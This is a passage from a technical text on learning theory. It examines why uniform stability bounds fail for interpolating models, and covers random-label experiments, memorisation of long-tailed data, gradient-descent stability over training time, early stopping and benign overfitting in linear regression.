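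The minimum-norm interpolator can fit any labels whenever the rows of X are linearly independent. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that no interpolating algorithm has non-trivial uniform stability, although such an algorithm may still be stable on average.

Deterministic classifiers have this problem even when they do not interpolate. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, observe that a classifier that always outputs +1 or −1 and has uniform stability below 1 must ignore its data. Its loss at any point can change only by 0 or 1, so stability below 1 means that replacing one example changes nothing. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the classifier must be the same for every dataset. The usual way around this is to measure the stability of a real-valued score before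 rounding it to a class, as Bousquet and Elisseeff did for classifiers. But if the score itself interpolates the labels, the squared-loss argument applies to it.

### Clean data do not help

The supremum in the definition of uniform stability includes datasets that the true distribution could never produce. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], and the label is +1 when x is at least ½ and −1 otherwise, with no noise. The nearest-neighbour rule fits the training data exactly and errs only between ½ and the midpoint of the nearest training inputs on either side of ½. Its expected error is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 for n = 1000. Its uniform stability is 1, because the supremum includes datasets that contain the point 0.9 with label −1, even though they have probability zero. With n = 100,000, the expected error falls to about 0.000005 and the uniform stability is still 1.

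Averaging over the datasets S alone would not fix this, because for any S with distinct inputs, flipping one label can change the loss by 1. The average has to cover the replacement example as well.

*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) sketches a proof that, for some interpolating regressions with small excess risk, a stability certificate based on the worst replacement stays above a constant on a non-negligible share of datasets. The label-flipping argument gives the same conclusion for every dataset with distinct inputs. Katende's experiments don't test the claim because the gradient descent runs did not interpolate. They ended with a training risk of about 0.064, slightly above the noise variance of 0.0625.

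### Random labels on real networks

Linear algebra is enough to show that linear regression with p > n can fit any labels, but experiments are needed to find out whether stochastic gradient descent can do the same with a deep network. Zhang and colleagues ran several comparisons, including the CIFAR-10 one described earlier, and all had the same outcome. The table gives error rates in percent for networks trained without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes.

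| Network | Data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| The same without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 18.00 | 0 | 89.88 |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
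| Fully connected, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

The networks fitted random labels without any retuning, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, they also fitted images replaced with random noise.

These numbers give a lower bound on uniform stability that doesn't depend on exact interpolation. Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap for every data distribution, including images with random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of about 0.90 on random labels, so the uniform stability of its training procedure must be about 0.9 or more at n = 50,000. The same value applies to the true labels, where the gap is only 0.14. For Inception V3 on ImageNet, the gap is 0.95 on random labels and 0.40 on true labels. The bound is less loose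 for the fully connected networks, whose gap on true labels is about half of it.

Regularisation does not reliably lower this value. With both dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels, which leaves a generalisation gap of 0.91. But AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show that uniform stability is large for that training procedure.

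Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform stability is "solely a property of the algorithm" and doesn't depend on how the labels are distributed. It is therefore the same for a network trained on true labels as for one trained on random labels. They add that the weakest notion of stability, which depends on the data and is equivalent to the generalisation gap, has been hard to use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repeats the objection to uniform stability and leaves open whether a weaker, data-dependent notion could explain how deep networks generalise.

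### Noisy labels put a floor under the gap

When the labels are noisy, an interpolator's generalisation gap is large on typical data too, since it equals the noise variance σ² plus the excess risk. The noise in y_i is independent of a model trained without example i, so that model's expected loss on the example is at least σ². A model trained with the example has zero loss on it, so the on-average stability parameter is also at least σ².

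A stability bound above σ² can therefore be valid for the generalisation gap but useless for bounding the excess risk. The bound in the earlier example was too large by a factor of two. If a bound is too large by any constant factor c > 1, the resulting guarantee on the excess risk is at least (c − 1)σ², however much data one collects.

A label confined to [−M, M] has a variance σ² of at most M², so the uniform stability of 4M² is at least four times σ². The resulting upper bound on the excess risk is at least 3M², whereas a model that always predicts 0 has an excess risk of at most M².

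*Fit without fear* (2021) works out the same problem for classification with two classes. Suppose the input determines the label, and we replace a fraction q of the labels with coin flips. No classifier can then have a test error below q/2, and guessing has an error of ½. An interpolating classifier has zero training error, so a bound on its generalisation gap is also a bound on its test error. The bound must lie between q/2 and ½ to be both true and informative. With q = 0.8 this range is 0.4 to 0.5, so a bound 1.25 times the lowest possible error is vacuous.

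This matters in practice because some interpolating models get close to the lower limit. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports experiments in which kernel methods fitted noisy labels exactly and still came close to the best possible error. With a Laplace kernel, a function of the distance between two inputs, the error stayed near the optimum even with 80% of the labels corrupted. The experimenters added the noise deliberately, because the best possible error on the original data might be zero, in which case classical bounds might still describe what happens.

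Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, concluded that stability analyses are poorly suited to models with zero training risk and non-zero population risk. They noted that the existing guarantees for interpolating rules such as nearest neighbour bound the population risk directly and bypass the gap. (Formal impossibility results, covering other kinds of bounds, came later.)

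### Memorising rare examples can improve predictions

Feldman argues that, on some data, an algorithm predicts worse if it avoids fitting labels that the other examples do not support. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i as the probability that the model predicts y_i at x_i when trained with that example, minus the same probability when trained without it. Averaged over examples and datasets, memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from the small difference between training on n and on n − 1 examples.

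Feldman's argument concerns long-tailed data, in which rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species and viewpoints, most of them uncommon. When a kind appears only once in the training set, the learner cannot distinguish a kind with a frequency of about 1/n, which will probably appear again in a test set of similar size, from an outlier that will never recur. If the other examples don't reveal the labels of these single examples, the learner must memorise all of them to get the useful ones right.

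One of Feldman's examples makes it easy to calculate how much test error a learner adds by not memorising labels. Half of the probability is on n/2 inputs with frequency 1/n each, and the other half is on n²/2 inputs with frequency 1/n² each. Each input's label is fixed by an independent coin flip, so knowing one label doesn't help predict another. For large n, about 68% of the training examples are inputs that appear only once. A learner that stores every label and one that guesses on inputs it has seen only once both have to guess on unseen inputs, so their expected errors differ only on the inputs seen once.

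| Learner | Training error | Error on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores every label | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Guesses on inputs seen once | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The learner with the smaller gap predicts worse, so anyone who chose between the two by their gaps, or by a stability bound that tracked the gaps perfectly, would pick the wrong one. A bound of twice the gap would also be vacuous for the better learner, since 0.68 is above the error of guessing. The labels contain no noise. The gap is large because the sample is too small to cover the rare inputs.

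Feldman proves a general version. Let τ be the expected frequency of an input that appears exactly once in the training set. Any algorithm's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ times the expected number of once-seen examples that it gets wrong. For example, a training set might have n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of input whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples appear once. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to a best achievable error of about 15%.

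Requiring small uniform stability can therefore increase error. An algorithm with uniform stability γ under 0–1 loss cannot memorise any label by more than γ. In a smaller problem with 5,000 kinds, ten classes and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that limiting memorisation to 0.5 adds about 0.015 to the best achievable error of 0.018. With 10,000 examples, it adds 0.035 to the best achievable error of 0.113.

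Even with noisy labels, fitting the label of an example seen only once is still the best policy if that label is the most likely one, although the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less reliable. When a mislabelled example has many similar examples in the training data, their labels provide evidence of the mistake, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

Some experiments support this account. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the model, and so limits memorisation. Feldman cites a comparison in which models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on the SVHN images of house numbers, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Feldman expects better methods to close some of this gap. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the account more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They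 estimated which training labels a network had memorised and found that removing those examples lowered test accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual images that looked alike, one from the training set and one from the test set, where the network needed the training image to classify the test image.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors can degrade a model when the noise rate is high, and says it is unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. The random-label experiments also show that networks memorise labels with no predictive value as readily as labels that have it.

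### Averaging escapes the proof but not the floor

The contrary-label proof fails for average-case stability because the replacement example is drawn from the data distribution. If the other examples already predict its label, training on it changes the loss on it little. Kutin and Niyogi define one such notion, cross-validation stability. An algorithm has cross-validation stability (β, δ) if, when a fresh example u replaces a training example, the loss at u changes by at most β with probability at least 1 − δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is then at most β + δ.

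In the nearest-neighbour example with clean labels, the loss at u is always 0 after the replacement. Before the replacement, it is 1 only if the model misclassified u, which has probability 1/(2n). So β = 0 and δ = 1/(2n). For n = 1000 the bound is 0.0005, which equals the true gap, whereas uniform stability gave a bound of 1.

If each label is now flipped independently with probability 0.1, the best possible error is 0.1. Away from the boundary at ½, the nearest-neighbour rule errs when exactly one of the labels of u and its neighbour is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bound rises to about 0.18 and is still exact, so subtracting 0.1 gives the correct excess risk of 0.08. This works only because we could calculate δ exactly. A bound 1.5 times too large would be 0.27, which guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 0.17.

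## Training long enough to interpolate exhausts the bound

The label-flipping argument applies to any algorithm that already fits its data, so it doesn't take training time into account. Gradient descent fits the data gradually. Its stability bound starts at zero, grows with every step, and can be informative early in training. For linear regression, one can calculate how large the bound is by the time the model interpolates.

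### Flat directions remove the time-independent bound

Hardt and colleagues proved two stability bounds for convex losses. The bound 2L²/(γn) holds for any number of steps, but it requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. Overparameterised regression is flat in at least p − n directions, so only the other bound, 2L² Σ η_t/n, applies, and it grows with training.

With fewer parameters than examples, a bound similar to the time-independent one still holds. The loss on a single example still curves only along φ(x), but full-batch gradient descent follows the average loss, whose second-derivative matrix is (2/n)XᵀX and which can curve in all p directions. The recursion for two training runs then holds with γ = 2μ_min/n, where μ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. The resulting stability bound is L²/μ_min, regardless of training time.

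When p > n, the n − 1 examples that the two datasets share curve the training risk in at most n − 1 directions. If the differing example pushes one run along some other direction, no shared example pulls that run back. The proof counts the gradient on the differing example only as a source of separation, so it gives only the bound that grows with the sum of the step sizes.

### The value of the bound at convergence

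The following calculation substitutes the convergence time into that bound. It assumes full-batch gradient descent from w = 0, a constant step size η ≤ 2/β, and a matrix K with the largest possible rank, min(n, p).

1. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the distance from the final fit by 1 − 2ημ/n. The component with the smallest eigenvalue converges last. Shrinking it to a share s of its starting size takes ηT ≈ n·ln(1/s)/(2μ_min).
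2. Putting this into 2L²ηT/n gives a stability bound of L²·ln(1/s)/μ_min.
3. The gradient of the squared loss on an example has length 2|residual|·‖φ(x)‖. If residuals can be as large as r, then L² = 4r²·max‖φ(x)‖².
4. The non-zero eigenvalues of K add up to its trace, Σ_i ‖φ(x_i)‖², which is at most n·max‖φ(x)‖². There are min(n, p) of them, and the smallest cannot exceed their average. So μ_min is at most n·max‖φ(x)‖²/min(n, p).
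5. The bound is therefore at least 4r²·ln(1/s)·min(n, p)/n.

The approximation in step 1 is accurate when 2ημ_min/n is small. Since β = 2·max‖φ(x)‖², the step size is at most 1/max‖φ(x)‖², and it follows from step 4 that 2ημ_min/n is below 2/min(n, p). Stochastic gradient descent has the same stability bound and makes the same progress per step on average, so the calculation also applies to it.

For p = 10, n = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the expression in step 5 is 0.018r², and it shrinks as n grows. Once p ≥ n, the ratio min(n, p)/n is 1, so with the same s the bound is at least 18.4r² for every n. At w = 0 the residual is the label itself, so r is at least the largest possible label size M. A model that always predicts 0 has a population risk of at most M². The stability bound reaches that value by the time 4·ln(1/s) = 1, when the slowest component has lost only 22% of its starting size.

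Step 5 holds with equality in the most favourable case, when the training feature vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Even then, the uniform stability parameter is large. After the same training, flipping one label from −M to M changes the loss at that example by 4M²(1 − s). For s = 0.1 this is 3.6M², while the bound is at least 9.2M². If training continues, the true change approaches 4M² but the bound keeps rising.

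The rise comes partly from treating L as a constant. As a model fits the differing example, its residual there shrinks, and so does the gradient. If the residual shrinks by the same factor 1 − 2ημ_min/n at each step, the pushes that separate the two runs form a geometric series, so the distance between the runs never exceeds L/μ_min. The logarithm disappears and the bound becomes L²/μ_min, as in the case p < n. For p ≥ n, this bound is still at least 4r².

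Most feature matrices have a smallest eigenvalue far below their average eigenvalue. In the earlier regression example with independent Gaussian features, n = 40 and p = 100, a typical feature vector has squared length 100 and the smallest eigenvalue of K is usually about 15. If we replace r² with the average squared label, 1.04, the bound at s = 0.01 is above 100, while the true gap is 0.67.

### Most of the training time goes into fitting noise

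The training risk can become small well before the slowest component has converged if the labels have little weight in that component, as clean labels often do. But label noise has the same variance σ² along all n eigenvectors, so fitting noisy labels exactly requires even the slowest component to converge.

A small change to an earlier example shows this. Let x be +1 or −1 and let y be x plus noise of +0.2 or −0.2, so that σ² = 0.04. Each possible input also has a private feature, equal to 0.1 for that input and 0 for all others. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, the model is overparameterised and can match any labels by using the private features to fit the errors. For n = 1000, the matrix K has one eigenvalue of 1000.01, for the signal, and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. With η = 0.5, a single step fits the signal almost completely. The noise left in the residuals is then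 multiplied by 0.99999 at each step.

| Steps | Training risk | Gap | Excess risk | Stability bound, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0392 | 0.0009 | 0.00004 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0327 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 58 |
| 460,000 | 0.000004 | 0.040 | 0.00004 | 2,680 |

The first four columns give rounded expected values, and the last uses r = 1.2, the largest label. From the first step onwards, the model's predictions on new inputs hardly change, because each new input has a private feature that training did not affect. The bound becomes vacuous after about 180 steps, when the noise in the residuals has shrunk by less than 0.2%. The bound is informative after one step, but the model is then still far from interpolating the data.

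### Other step sizes and algorithms

Smaller steps don't help, because the bound and the training progress both depend on the sum of the step sizes. With η_t = c/t, the sum grows only like c·ln T, so reaching a share s takes about s^(−n/(2cμ_min)) steps. For 1,000 orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, a constant step size of 1 reaches s = 0.1 after about 1,150 steps. Steps of size 1/t take about 10^500 steps to get there, and the bound then has the same value. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for the non-convex bound. With steps of size 1/t, that bound is of order n^(−α)·ln T for some α below 1. Lowering the training risk to ε takes about ε^(−n) steps, so the bound becomes n^(1−α)·ln(1/ε), which grows with n.

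Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for long runs with small, tuned steps keeps the sum of the step sizes below D√(n/2)/L, where D is the distance from the start to a minimiser of the training risk. The nearest interpolating solution lies within r√(n/μ_min) of zero. Substituting this bound for D, with L = 2r·max‖φ(x)‖, shows that when p ≥ n the slowest component always keeps at least about half its starting size, so the guarantee never covers an interpolating model.

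A ridge penalty λ‖w‖² restores curvature in every direction but stops the model from fitting the data exactly. Along an eigenvalue μ, the ridge solution leaves a share nλ/(μ + nλ) of the label unfitted. Reducing this share to s on the slowest component, where μ = μ_min, requires a λ that makes the ridge stability bound L²/(λn) equal to L²(1 − s)/(sμ_min). For s = 0.1, the bound is 9L²/μ_min, compared with 2.3L²/μ_min for gradient descent without a penalty.

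Accelerating gradient descent makes its stability bound grow faster with the number of steps T. In *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) showed that a linear loss attains the bound 2ηL²T/n for full-batch gradient descent. For Nesterov's accelerated method on quadratic losses, they obtained the bound 4ηL²T²/n, which a linear loss also attains. Acceleration reduces the optimisation error, the excess of the training risk over its minimum, at a rate of 1/T² instead of 1/T, but the T² in the stability bound cancels that advantage.

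They also proved that, for convex smooth losses on a bounded domain, the uniform stability and optimisation error of any iterative algorithm add up to at least a constant times 1/√n. This is a worst-case result over losses and data distributions, so both quantities can be small together on particular data. For an interpolating model, this lower bound of order 1/√n is much weaker than the constant lower bound from label flipping.

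Another approach replaces strong convexity with gradient dominance, a condition under which the gradient can be small only where the training risk is close to its minimum. This condition permits flat valleys, and overparameterised regression satisfies it. Richards and Kuzborskij describe bounds of this kind that do not grow with training time. For shallow networks the bound is 1/n times a condition number that grows like n/d for inputs of dimension d. The factors of n cancel, so more data doesn't reduce the bound.

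In practice, longer training often does no harm. The survey *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) criticises most stability bounds for growing with training time until they become vacuous, while experiments have linked longer training to better generalisation. It singles out a bound by Kuzborskij and Lampert as remarkably tight, but that bound covers only a single pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues also note that the worst-case growth they proved is not commonly observed.

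### The parameters grow during training

The calculation above held r fixed. In overparameterised regression with noisy labels, the parameter vector itself grows as the model fits the noise, and bounds that control the gradient through the parameter norm grow with it. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, worked out how soon this makes such a bound vacuous. They started from a stability theorem by Teng, Ma and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Understanding Generalization via Decomposing Excess Risk Dynamics*. Up to constants and logarithms, the adapted theorem limits the excess risk of gradient descent after T steps to

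(1 + (V + B_T)²)/√n + ‖w*‖²/(ηT) + ηT(V + B_T)²/n,

where w* is the true parameter vector, V is a limit on the size of the noise and B_T is the largest norm that the parameters have reached. The first term also contains a factor for the strength of the signal, left out here because it doesn't change with time. The features have length at most 1.

The noise makes B_T grow. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ_i, it contributes σ²(1 − (1 − 2ημ_i/n)^T)²/μ_i to the expected squared norm of the parameters. While ηTμ_i is small compared with n, this is about 4σ²(ηT/n)²μ_i. Xu and colleagues show that each of the n eigenvalues μ_i is at least of order τ. Here τ is the sum of the feature covariance's eigenvalues λ_i after the few largest are removed, so that each remaining one is at most about 1/n of the remaining sum. Summing over the n components, the expected squared norm is therefore at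 least of order τ(ηT)²/n.

Substituting this into the last term of the bound gives at least τ(ηT)³/n², which reaches a constant once ηT is of order n^(2/3)/τ^(1/3). If τ is constant and n is a million, this happens when ηT is about 10,000.

The true excess risk stays small for longer. Assuming that w* has bounded norm and that the features are sums of independent, light-tailed components with finite total variance, Xu and colleagues prove that it goes to zero for every T at which ηT grows with n but more slowly than n. This needs mild conditions on the eigenvalues λ_k. A fixed covariance with infinitely many features meets them unless its eigenvalues decay too fast, for example exponentially. Under the stronger conditions for benign overfitting, the excess risk stays small for ever. Their four example spectra compare as follows:

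| Eigenvalues λ_k of the feature covariance | Stability bound vacuous from ηT of order | Excess risk goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−α), with 1 < α < 2 | n^((α+1)/3) | while ηT grows more slowly than n |
| 1/(k·log^β(k+1)), with β > 1 | n^(2/3), up to logarithms | for ever |
| n^(1+δ) equal eigenvalues adding up to 1 | n^(2/3) | for ever |
| n^a eigenvalues adding up to 1 and about n^b smaller ones also adding up to 1, with a < 1 < b | n^(2/3) | for ever |

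For the power law, a finer version of their theorem extends the safe period beyond ηT = n. With α = 1.5, n = 1,000,000 and all constants set to 1, the stability bound is vacuous from ηT = 100,000, while the excess risk bound remains useful until ηT is about 4 million. For α ≥ 2, the parameters grow too slowly for the argument to show that the stability bound becomes vacuous before ηT reaches n.

Vanishing excess risk is less impressive for the last two spectra. Their largest eigenvalue goes to zero as n grows and w* has bounded norm, so a model that always predicts 0 also has excess risk that goes to zero. The power-law and logarithmic spectra keep a signal of fixed strength, so they are the informative comparisons.

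The vacuity result concerns only the stability bound that limits the gradient using the parameter norm. Xu and colleagues mention a finer stability analysis that avoids this assumption, but it needs either noise-free labels or decreasing step sizes.

### Early stopping

If a model fits the signal before the noise, training can stop in between, where stability bounds work well. With ηT = √n, the bound 2L²ηT/n is 2L²/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. Richards and Kuzborskij prove that early-stopped gradient descent on shallow networks approaches the lowest possible risk even with noisy labels.

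Xu and colleagues ran regressions with 1,000 Gaussian features and compared the lowest excess risk reached during training with that of the minimum-norm interpolator, to which gradient descent converges. Their loss includes a factor of ½, which does not change the ratios.

| Eigenvalues λ_i | n | Lowest excess risk during training | Minimum-norm interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | 50 | 0.269 | 50.5 |
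| 1/i² | 100 | 0.214 | 43.5 |
| 1/i² | 200 | 0.161 | 36.9 |
| 1/(i·log²(i+1)) | 50 | 0.381 | 74.4 |
| 1/(i·log²(i+1)) | 100 | 0.298 | 82.4 |
| 1/(i·log²(i+1)) | 200 | 0.241 | 83.6 |

At n = 50 with eigenvalues 1/i², the excess risk at interpolation is 188 times the lowest excess risk. In theory, the excess risk at interpolation vanishes for the logarithmic spectrum. In these experiments, that spectrum does worse than 1/i², and its excess risk does not fall as n rises from 50 to 200. The theoretical result applies to infinitely many features and very large n, and the improvement is only logarithmic in n. With 1,000 features, a larger n also brings the model closer to the interpolation threshold.

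They also trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 300 passes, after randomly changing a share of the training labels but none of the test labels.

| Corrupted training labels | Lowest test error during training | Test error at the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.07% | 1.13% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.75% | 10.16% | 8.41 |
| 20% | 2.88% | 19.90% | 17.02 |
| 30% | 2.18% | 27.94% | 25.76 |
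| 40% | 2.57% | 35.15% | 32.58 |
| 50% | 2.71% | 42.95% | 40.24 |

The final error is close to the share of corrupted labels, so the network reproduces much of the noise on new images. The lowest error does not rise steadily with the noise, which suggests that differences of a point or less between rows are due to chance. The lowest errors are also identified in hindsight, whereas a practitioner would have to choose the stopping point with a validation set and could miss the minimum.

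The stability bound grows with longer training, and when labels are corrupted, the model does get worse. With clean labels, though, training to the end makes the model only 0.06 percentage points worse. Early stopping therefore can't explain why the models that first made interpolation puzzling still predict well after training until they fit all their data.

### Bounding signal and noise separately

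Teng and colleagues observe that neural networks fit signal quickly and noise slowly. Fitting the signal produces large gradients and moves the parameters a long way, which inflates a stability bound even though learning the signal does no harm. They therefore apply stability only to the noise. For linear regression the argument has four steps:

1. Gradient descent from zero is linear in the labels. The parameters after T steps are the sum of those from a run on the noise-free labels φ(x_i)ᵀw* and those from a run on the noise alone.
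2. The error on a new input is the sum of the errors of the two runs. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the excess risk is at most twice the excess risk of the signal run plus twice that of the noise run.
3. For the noise run, a stability bound gives terms of order ηT(V + B)²/n and (1 + (V + B)²)/√n. Here B is the largest norm that the parameters reach in the noise run alone.
4. For the signal run, uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for all parameter vectors of limited size at once, gives a term of order 1/√n. The signal not yet fitted adds ‖w*‖²/(ηT).

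With a constant step size and T of order √n, the total is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The improvement over plain stability is a smaller constant on the growing term. For example, if the noise is at most 0.1, the full run reaches a norm of 10 and the noise run reaches a norm of 1, then (V + B)² falls from 102 to 1.21, which shrinks the growing term by a factor of 84.

On noisy data, the split does not change how long training can run, as a function of n, before the bound becomes vacuous. Xu and colleagues' lower bound on the parameter norm comes entirely from the noise, so it also applies to B. When the tail sum is constant, the growing term therefore still reaches a constant by ηT of order n^(2/3). The noise floor also returns, because Teng and colleagues drop a term that is never positive to get from the gap of the noise run to its excess risk. At interpolation this term is about −σ²,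 so what remains cannot fall below σ².

With clean labels, the noise run never leaves zero, V and B are both 0, and the growing term vanishes. The bound then improves for as long as training continues, and it covers a model that interpolates. However, the guarantee comes from uniform convergence over a ball of radius ‖w*‖, not from stability.

The method also works for one non-convex problem, estimating a low-rank diagonal matrix X* from noisy measurements by writing it as UUᵀ and training U. For d × d matrices, the coefficient of the term that grows with time falls from dV² + tr(X*) to dV². Teng and colleagues also tested the idea on small neural networks, using synthetic data and MNIST. Early in training, the excess risk of the full run followed that of the signal run, and later it followed that of the noise run.

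## Benign overfitting: when exact fitting of noise does little harm

The stability bounds above fail well before gradient descent has finished fitting noisy labels. This matters because some models that fit noise still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution that gradient descent reaches when started from zero. It depends on the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … of the feature covariance Σ, each of which is the variance of the features along one direction.

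### Ten strong directions and a million weak ones

Suppose we have n = 1000 examples with independent Gaussian features, ten with variance 1 and a million with variance 10⁻⁶. The true function depends only on the ten features with variance 1, but the learner is not given this information, and the minimum-norm interpolator fits all 1000 noisy labels exactly.

The weak part of each feature vector has a squared length of about 1, because its million variances of 10⁻⁶ sum to 1. The inner product between the weak parts of two different examples is a sum of a million terms with random signs, and typically has a magnitude of about 0.001. The weak parts are therefore nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so they add approximately the identity matrix to the kernel matrix K.

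For the ten strong weights, this has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 0.001‖w‖², which shrinks them by about 0.1%. Otherwise they are estimated as they would be in a regression with ten parameters, where label noise adds about (10/1000)σ² = 0.01σ² of excess risk.

The rest of each label is mostly its noise ε_i. The interpolator fits this noise by adding roughly ε_i times the weak part of example i to the weak weights. This adds ε_i × 1 to the prediction at example i, which is enough to fit the label. At a new input, each of the 1000 noise terms adds only about ±0.001 ε_i to the prediction, and the mean square of their sum is 1000 × 10⁻⁶ × σ² = 0.001σ².

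Noise therefore adds about 0.011σ² to the excess risk in total. If we knew which ten features were strong, ordinary least squares on those alone would have an excess risk of 0.0101σ². The true generalisation gap is about 1.011σ², but the stability bound L²/μ_min from the previous section is above 40σ² here, because a feature vector has an average squared length of 11 and the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 0.95.

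### The theorem

Bartlett and colleagues measure how widely the variance is spread with two effective ranks:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both ranks exclude the k largest eigenvalues and measure roughly how many directions share the remaining variance. If m equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal m. If one remaining eigenvalue is much larger than the rest combined, both are close to 1. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

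The number of strong directions, k*, is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b > 1 is a constant. The theorem assumes that:

- the features have mean zero and, along the eigenvectors of Σ, are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- each label is φ(x)ᵀw* plus sub-Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ²;
- there are enough directions to fit any n labels.

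If k* is less than a certain constant fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most

c‖w*‖²λ_1 · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c·log(1/δ)·σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the bias, the error that would remain even with noise-free labels because n examples do not determine w* exactly. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise. The expected excess risk has a matching lower bound of (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). If k* is larger than the permitted fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c. The constant c depends only on the tails of the features, though it can also absorb the ratio of the noise's tail scale to σ.

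In the example, r_9 = 2 and r_10 = 1,000,000, so k* = 10 for any b up to 1000. R_10 is also 1,000,000, so the variance is σ²(10/1000 + 1000/1,000,000) = 0.011σ², up to constants.

The size of K determines the variance term. Let z_i be the length-n vector of the i-th feature across the training examples, divided by √λ_i. Then K = Σ_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ, and the noise adds σ² Σ_i λ_i² z_iᵀK⁻²z_i to the expected excess risk.

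1. Let τ be the sum of the eigenvalues after the k*-th. Because r_{k*} is large compared with n, the weak directions contribute a matrix to K whose eigenvalues are all within a constant factor of τ.
2. For a weak direction, ‖z_i‖² is about n and K⁻² is at most of order 1/τ², so its term in the sum is at most of order nλ_i²/τ². Adding these up gives n/R_{k*}.
3. A strong direction has a large λ_i, but the same λ_i makes K large along z_i. The two effects cancel, leaving a term of order 1/n however large λ_i is. The k* strong directions together give k*/n.

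Overfitting is benign when r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. These conditions are in tension, because there must be enough small eigenvalues to spread the fitted noise over many directions, but their sum must be small enough that the interpolator still recovers the signal. With p equal eigenvalues, for instance, R_0 = p, so a very large p makes the variance n/p tiny. But r_0 also equals p, and the interpolator spreads the signal across so many directions that it recovers almost none of it. This is why the excess risk stayed high in the earlier regression with features of equal variance.

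An unspecified constant matters much less here than in a stability bound. Because c multiplies the excess risk and not the generalisation gap, the bound has no σ² floor and goes to zero whenever overfitting is benign.

### Sharper bounds

The bias term above is crude. In the example it is about 0.105‖w*‖², far more than shrinking ten weights by 0.1% could cost. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced it, up to constants, by

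Σ_{i>k} λ_i(w*_i)² + (τ/n)² Σ_{i≤k} (w*_i)²/λ_i,

where τ is the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th. Any signal in the weak directions is lost entirely, and the strong weights suffer only from the shrinkage. For the example this gives 10⁻⁶‖w*‖², about 100,000 times less than the old term. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove lower bounds that match up to constants when the signs of the true weights are random.

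Their upper bounds assume that the part of K that comes from the weak directions has eigenvalues of comparable size. They don't assume independent features, so they cover many kernel methods, such as polynomial kernels on bounded data. The bounds also hold with a ridge penalty. If a few strong directions carry a signal that is large compared with the noise, a negative penalty can help because it undoes some of the shrinkage.

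Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, remove the unknown constants. They start from a formula that several groups derived for Gaussian features, partly by non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Choose κ so that the fractions L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) add up to n. Each L_i is the share of the signal in direction i that the interpolator learns, and its expected risk is approximately

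E·(σ² + Σ_i (1 − L_i)²λ_i(w*_i)²), with E = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²).

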